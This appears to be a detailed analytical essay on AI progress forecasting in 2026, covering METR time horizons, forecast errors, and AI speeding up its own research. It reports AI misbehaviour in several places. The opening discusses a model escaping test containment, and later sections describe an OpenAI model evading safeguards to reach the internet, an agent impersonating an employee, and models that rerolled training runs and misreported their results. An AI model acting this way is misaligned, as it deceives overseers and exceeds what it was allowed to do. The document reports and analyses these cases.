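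The right response depends partly on why the attack happened. If the model did what its instructions implied and the test environment failed to contain it, better containment may be enough. If training taught the model to pursue its goal by any means available, better containment would not fix the cause, and other laboratories that train models in similar ways would probably have the same problem. The laboratory may not be able to tell which explanation is right. People who want to press ahead tend to treat such an attack as a security fault, while supporters of a halt see it as evidence about how developers train all their models.

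If the attack came in the third week after training, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would already have ended, and the model might be helping to build its successor. A legal wait of 60 days would still be keeping it from that work.

OpenAI faced a milder version of this choice in September, when an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, though no law required it to.

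## What tests and past forecasts show about the pace of progress

The faster AI improves, the less time governments have to choose between these policies. The most closely watched measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it can complete.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time, a method that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out step by step. The curve has the form

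ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

where *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the model has an even chance. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which success is four times as likely as failure.

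According to 80,000 Hours, the best models of September 2026 have a 50 per cent horizon of more than 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about three hours. If *h* is 16 hours, *β* is about 0.83. The curve then gives a 91 per cent chance of success on a one-hour task, and reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of less than four minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

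A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that a successful run costs about 3 per cent of what a person would charge, and that this share has stayed roughly constant as the tasks have grown. The longer horizons have therefore not come from developers spending more and more relative to the cost of human work.

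GPT-2 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and GPT-4 could do tasks that take them a few minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. More recent growth has been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. 80,000 Hours now puts it at four months for the whole period since 2024.

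### Extrapolating from three hours

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, and a year is about 2,000. The horizon must double 5.8 times to get from three hours to 167, and 9.4 times to reach 2,000. The table's projections start from September 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, at 80% success | 4 months | August 2028 | Late 2029 |
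| 3 hours, at 80% success | 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 4 months | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 7 months | About September 2028 | Late 2030 |

An error in the starting point shifts these dates less than an error in the doubling time. METR (2026) calculates that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raise 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. If the true 80 per cent horizon were six hours, each date in the first two rows would come one doubling earlier (four or seven months). Choosing between the two doubling times moves the date for month-long tasks by almost a year and a half.

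The doubling time is measured more reliably than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, including tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

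A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the progress just after GPT-4 was probably easier than METR's graph suggests. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily, so the flat stretch does not explain the fast growth of the past two years.

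### What the measure leaves out

METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It has about 230, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its best estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Forecasts of when AI will complete month-long and year-long tasks therefore depend on extending the trend far beyond what METR has measured.

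METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can check, and most involve programming. METR times people who have never seen the code before. Wiblin suggests that someone who already knew it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Measured against such a person, the model's horizon would be a tenth as long, and at a four-month doubling time it would take another 13 months to regain its original length.

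Compounding errors also help to explain why horizons can grow so quickly. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 steps. If its error rate halves to 0.5 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 40 steps. On this simple model, a horizon that doubles every four months implies an error rate per step that halves every four months.

But mistakes are not equally likely at every moment. If they were, the 50 per cent horizon would be about three times as long as the 80 per cent one. In the September figures, it is more than five times as long. Part of that gap may come from METR's choice of curve, and part probably arises because models cannot do some tasks at all. On tasks of about two hours, close to its 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and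 had mixed results on the rest. A company would have gained nothing by letting it retry the tasks it always failed.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers activities outside programming, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and expects time horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The trend may therefore hold for most kinds of work, with AI reaching a given time horizon years earlier in some than in others.

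The gap between METR's measure and performance on real tasks is large even inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. One extrapolation puts the 80 per cent horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real tasks and 177 times Google's. The first ratio implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. Naam's comparison exaggerates the failure of METR's measure, because 26.7 hours is far above the three hours that 80,000 Hours gives. Three hours is 15 times OpenAI's estimate.

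A 15-fold gap still matters a great deal. Starting from 12 minutes, models would reach month-long tasks at the end of 2029 if their horizon doubled every four months, and in spring 2032 if it doubled every seven. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, though four months is a short period. Some tasks that employees give the models may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are.

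### Whether the gains carry over to other work

METR has begun to test models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best test designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, so the models are improving at this kind of judgement from a low starting point.

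Models have very quickly closed most of the gap with people on puzzles that people find easy. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored below 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz gives 79 per cent in the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 30-point difference between OpenAI's two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model.

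In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for the remaining failures by writing 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly at the first attempt. When models had to be right on repeated attempts and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent. This lower figure matters more to a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

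AI models look much more capable on tests of separate office tasks than on tests that simulate longer stretches of work. OpenAI built GDPval, a set of separate, well-specified tasks, with experienced professionals from 44 occupations. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40 per cent of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time, though the graders were AI models. AA-Briefcase simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of untidy files and colleagues who want different things. Fable 5 led that test too, but met every requirement in only about 3 per cent of tasks.

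Newer models had not closed this gap by November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six of them fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Some researchers have gone further and put agents in charge of whole projects. Wiblin described several of these trials in July:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Models had gone from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
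- In the AI Village, models raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. They spent too much time planning and too little carrying out the plans.
- Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave a model a café in Stockholm. It arranged electricity and managed two baristas over Slack, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them, and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
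- Another Andon Labs agent ran a shop in San Francisco, whose balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

The eggs and the false identity are better evidence of incompetence than the losses, because most new cafés run by people also fail. Models have improved since a year or two earlier, when those in the AI Village needed people to step in before they could achieve anything. Nobody has measured whether the gap between tidy and untidy work is narrowing, which Wiblin considers one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. If the gap stays the same, untidy work will follow programming by a fixed number of years. If it widens, the extrapolated dates will be little help in predicting when AI will be able to do whole jobs.

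### What the solved mathematical problems show

Mathematics is the tidiest kind of work, and AI has transformed it in half a year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than among recent human results, so AI has not succeeded merely by searching for counterexamples.

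These results refute the idea that language models can only rearrange what they have read. They also show that models can sustain a very long argument, which matters for any long task. But mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check a proof. A model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. Running a café doesn't allow this, because each failed attempt costs money and takes time.

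In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. It tried the possible approaches one after another, then completed a laborious proof that a human mathematician had begun and given up. All the ideas it needed were already in the mathematical literature. The same persistence and wide knowledge should also help AI find flaws in software, which is more worrying for catastrophic risk than the mathematics itself. They would help less with choosing which problems are worth solving.

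80,000 Hours expects AI to start solving more open problems in theoretical physics, computer science, and chemical and biological modelling within one or two years. Success in biological modelling would be stronger evidence of general scientific ability than proving another hundred theorems, because a model of a cell can be internally consistent and still be wrong about how the cell behaves.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

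The best-known forecast built on this kind of evidence is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. It described AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. AI 2027 is meant as one detailed story of how events might go, but it includes many numbers that anyone could check.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on those numbers had been running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, more data had raised this to about 75 per cent. At that pace, the events that the scenario placed between January and December 2027 would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had given a later range, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected the growth of compute and staff to slow.

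Their own forecasts have moved both earlier and later, and they cover several milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than keep the world's best human team but have no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, a much higher bar than AGI.

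| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, the scenario | Automated programming to superintelligence | During 2027 |
| About the end of 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Even odds by late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026, all the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
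| November 2026, all the authors of the update | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

The April revision depended partly on new measurements and partly on judgement. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80 per cent horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At a steady four-month doubling time, models would still not reach a one-year horizon until late 2029, so a date of mid-2028 requires growth to speed up. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August, nobody knows which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder, and people strongly disagree about whether the trend will accelerate.

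The November revision, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), instead relied mainly on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4 per cent. The project concluded that its model was wrong. That may be right, but the error could instead be in METR's estimate, which had a wide range, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

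Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence because several of them start from the same METR estimate or from Anthropic's own figures. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

### What researchers and company heads expect

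AI researchers give much later dates in large surveys, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which the even-odds date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. Other participants in the same survey estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their even-odds date was 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year difference suggests that many participants had no settled view. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

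That survey took place before reasoning models and useful agents existed, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. 80,000 Hours finds that every group of experts it has reviewed has greatly shortened its estimates in recent years, and that many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years. If a group keeps moving its forecast earlier, its current forecast is probably still too late. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, so the direction of its next revision is harder to predict.

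Three prominent researchers made statements in late 2026 that newspapers could easily present as agreement, although they concern different events.

| Who and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Shane Legg, 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
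| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years, so by late 2029 |

Hassabis's statement appeared in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which most people could not do. Legg, who founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). That sounds like a lower bar than Hassabis's, so the two forecasts are compatible even though Legg's date is earlier.

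Hassabis described these views as "updating nearer and nearer", but the date has changed little since January 2025, when he expected AGI in probably three to five years, which meant 2028 to 2030. The big change came just before that, as he had been talking about ten years in autumn 2024. A forecast that stays at about 2029 as that year approaches is more credible than one that is always three years away. Hassabis and Legg see unreleased models, but they also lead a company that benefits when investors believe AGI is near.

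Christiano's statement, which Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), is about danger as well as timing. Someone who shares Legg's forecast could still reject Christiano's statement because they think AI will be controllable. Christiano had been more tentative in March, when he wrote that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. The lack of such evidence is a good reason to prepare, but it does not make transformative AI likely to arrive in any one of those four years.

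### How wrong forecasts have been

Forecasts of test results and revenue have come due often enough to show errors in both directions.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Greenblatt's plausible fast case for the 50% time horizon by August 2025 | 8 hours | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Too fast |
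| Forecasters in a 2025 survey, on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| The same forecasters, on AI companies' combined revenue | About half the true figure | | Too slow |
| AI 2027, on OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Todd, on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | Top of the scale by September | Much too slow |
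| Cotra, on the 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by early March | Probably too slow |

Cotra made this last forecast on 14 January 2026, giving an 80 per cent chance that the answer would be below 40 hours. Within weeks she considered it "much too conservative". METR may never be able to tell whether the forecast was right, because its original tasks cannot distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

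Forecasting errors look different when measured in time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an eight-hour horizon about six months later than Greenblatt had forecast. Todd had expected AI to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it did so roughly four years early. Both forecasters were following the evidence closely. Todd's error was larger because developers had found a method that suited mathematics unusually well, and forecasters find such discoveries much harder to foresee than the continuation of a trend.

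Forecasters also tend to follow recent events too closely. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy expected that making AI agents work would take another decade, but two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin made both mistakes about mathematics. A year or two before 2026 he suggested that AI was on the verge of a mathematical renaissance. In July 2026 he remarked that this had not happened, "at least not yet", but it began within about two months.

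None of these results directly tests a forecast of AGI or catastrophic capability. They show how well people predict test scores and sales a year or so ahead, but forecasting AGI also requires judging which scores would amount to it. A good record on one measure is also limited evidence about the others. For example, AI 2027 predicted OpenAI's revenue almost exactly but overestimated how fast AI would improve at programming tests.

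Readers should expect even the most careful forecast to be off by a year or two in either direction. Kokotajlo's even-odds date for an automated coder moved by about 18 months in a single quarter. Anyone whose best guess for AGI is 2029 should therefore take 2027 seriously, and also expect a considerable chance that 2031 will pass without it. Given the evidence, no one should be confident that dangerous AI will arrive by 2030 or that it won't.

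## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that AI will do more and more AI research itself. A better model would help researchers find better algorithms, which would produce a still better model, and so on. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours thinks it could fit three to five years of progress into less than one, and take AI from almost AGI to far beyond it in a few months. Without the loop, progress depends on companies buying more chips and hiring more people, which will become difficult around 2030.

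Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe two ways AI could speed up its own development. AI agents could improve their own algorithms, including the ones that make them good at research. Or a model could produce training data, learn from it and then produce better data, with no change to the training method. Developers already do this on a small scale when they train new models on older models' confirmed answers. Clymer and colleagues call both routes to rapid improvement speculative.

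### When progress would accelerate

A loop does not have to accelerate, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of compute stays fixed. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of compute, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. Suppose also that

*S* ∝ *E*^*r*

so that each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. More efficient AI does more research on the same chips, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. The percentage growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *E*^(*r* − 1). If *r* is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

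Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Earlier work at Epoch AI estimated it at about 0.8 for computer chess and about 1.4 for image recognition. The table shows how much the value of *r* matters if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Value of *r* | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
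|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | About 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | About 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | About 15 months |

These estimates don't establish whether the loop would accelerate, because they come from past data in which researchers are hard to count, and the value for language models could fall as the easier discoveries run out.

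### Two brakes

An AI agent can propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it may take thousands of chips for days, and small tests can mislead because some methods work much better at large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, shows how keenly researchers compete for chips. After the company restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, their share of the chips in one group of training experiments fell by 59 per cent within a week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips.

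Fixed compute can greatly weaken the feedback loop. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. If AI multiplied labour but compute stayed fixed, *r* would have to exceed 2, not 1, for progress to accelerate. On Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, progress would slow down. Past estimates of *r* may also be too high for this purpose, because researchers' compute was also growing and produced some of the gains. But better algorithms let many experiments run on less compute, and companies are still adding compute quickly.

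The other brake is the work that AI cannot yet do. If AI makes a share *a* of a job *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *k*)

times faster. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's job and becomes ten times faster. A job that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours for everything else and 5 for coding. That makes it 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would be only twice as fast. OpenAI accordingly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and limit future progress.

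The tasks AI can't speed up limit the overall gain less as AI learns to do more of the job. If AI made 90 per cent of the job ten times faster, the whole job would become 5.3 times faster. Speeding up the last few tasks therefore helps far more than speeding up the first few, and a company could go from modest gains to very large ones in a short time.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents now complete many of the tasks that researchers give them. A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October the agents finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied greatly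 by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for complex coding of the systems that run finished models.

These percentages cover only tasks that someone chose to delegate. Researchers presumably keep much of the work they expect agents to fail at, so 46 per cent is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI can do. Researchers may also have learned to choose more suitable tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved.

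The amount of agent work has grown faster than the success rate. For every day a human researcher worked, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August and 5.7 by October. These totals include time spent on useless experiments, so they are a poor measure of results. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

People still supply most of the important ideas, though this may be changing. When OpenAI staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to humans, but they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' poor research judgement. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. Clymer and colleagues say AI has automated most of a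 company's research and engineering when losing the AI would hurt the company more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. By that test, OpenAI is fairly close to having automated most of this work, if its staff can judge such a trade.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would need for them, so thousands of trivial jobs don't inflate the figure, but Claude itself supplies some of the ratings.

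### Tests of whole research projects

Agents have done much worse when nobody divides the research into tasks for them. Owen and Bye at Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a technique humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That technique was absent from the models' training data.

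On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after allowing for this. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, though the model reported that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, though their own notes indicated that this was misleading. Their reports also exaggerated how new their methods were. A company using such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved.

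Lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because two newer models had probably read the paper describing the human method and still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test covers one technique and sets a high standard, because the human method was a success that its inventors chose to publish, and most research ideas fail. A fairer test would give a typical human researcher the same budget and measure how often that person did better.

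In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up the results. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the two papers and rejected both. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, and the judges' unusual familiarity with the problems may have made them strict, but automated research would have to satisfy people like them. In Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models also fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems, though they had only 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

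These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Its agents mostly work within projects that people have planned, and people discard what is useless. AI can greatly speed up such research without being able to run it. But if people have to choose every direction and check every result, their time will limit how much AI can speed up its own development.

### Why researchers feel faster than research moves

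In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They gave these estimates by responding with emoji to informal Slack polls, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An earlier survey found a median speedup of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users, according to a LessWrong post by wunan, who suspected that even these figures were inflated. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes coders about twice as productive.

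People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The models are much better now, but it is still hard to judge how much they help. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

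Controlled trials have become harder to run. In a later study, METR (2026) found that programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Such a trial underestimates AI's value because it leaves out the tasks where AI helps most.

Even accurate answers would not measure research progress. A programmer may write ten times as much code because ideas have become easy to try, yet find good ideas no more often than before. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if coding had taken up half of a programmer's time and every idea still needed a fixed amount of other work, useful code output could at most double. Any larger increase must include code that people would not previously have thought worth writing.

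In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers must become for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from better software and more compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve about two and a half to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is roughly tenfold.

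The next table applies Cotra's reasoning in the other direction. It assumes that compute normally grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, and it does not account for discoveries getting harder once the easy ones have been made.

| What AI makes faster | Researchers' whole job | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (half the job), 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.07 times |
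| Coding (half the job), 10 times | 1.8 times | 1.35 times | 1.15 times |
| The whole job, 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| The whole job, 12 times | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |

So a company could move only twice as fast even if its staff were right about being 12 times faster. Faster coding alone could not produce that doubling, because under the same assumptions even instant coding would make the company less than 1.2 times as fast. For staff to do their whole job 12 times faster, the tasks that AI does not speed up must have taken no more than 8 per cent of their time before. That is hard to believe when agents still show poor research judgement. Either AI helps with much more than coding, or staff exaggerate and something else explains part of any doubling.

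### Did AI speed up in the summer?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

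According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's model improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training.

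The scores support Amodei on the direction of change, but not on the date. METR found that progress sped up from October 2025, well before the summer. AI's contribution to that progress may have grown since then, which would fit what he wrote. In August, however, Anthropic's public risk report said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

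A new method could also explain a jump of this size. Epoch AI found that progress on its capability index became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and when AI was doing little AI research. The larger pretraining run behind Anthropic's Mythos may have had a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but outsiders cannot test them.

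Amodei is probably right that AI now contributes substantially to faster progress at Anthropic. His claim about the whole industry has less support, since METR's main estimate covers one company and outsiders cannot see much of the evidence behind it. Even so, the size of the speed-up surprised several informed observers. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, about the same as the table's figure for faster coding alone.

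### What would settle it

Independent evaluators would need to test several companies' internal models on questions the companies had not seen, and record when staff first used each model. They would also need to know how much compute went into training and experiments, to distinguish the effects of better software from those of more compute. If software progress kept accelerating at several companies while compute grew at its usual rate, the best explanation would be that AI was speeding up its own development, especially if the companies that used agents most also made the largest gains.

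Public contests are a smaller test of whether AI can speed up its own development. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware, so faster records must come from better software. Contestants publish their code, and in April METR sorted the contributions into those from humans and those from AI agents. However, techniques that help a small model may not help a large one.

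METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a demanding test of acceleration: whether effective compute will grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. That would require about a three-million-fold increase, compared with the usual 144-fold in two years. The last two-year period that could qualify starts in January 2027, so the present twofold speed-up would have to become at least threefold very soon.

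Before then, the following signs would help an observer tell the two cases apart.

| Sign | Latest evidence | By 2028, if the loop is taking hold | By 2028, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress compared with the period before October 2025 | About 1.9 times at Anthropic | 3 times or more, and rising at several companies | Steady or falling back |
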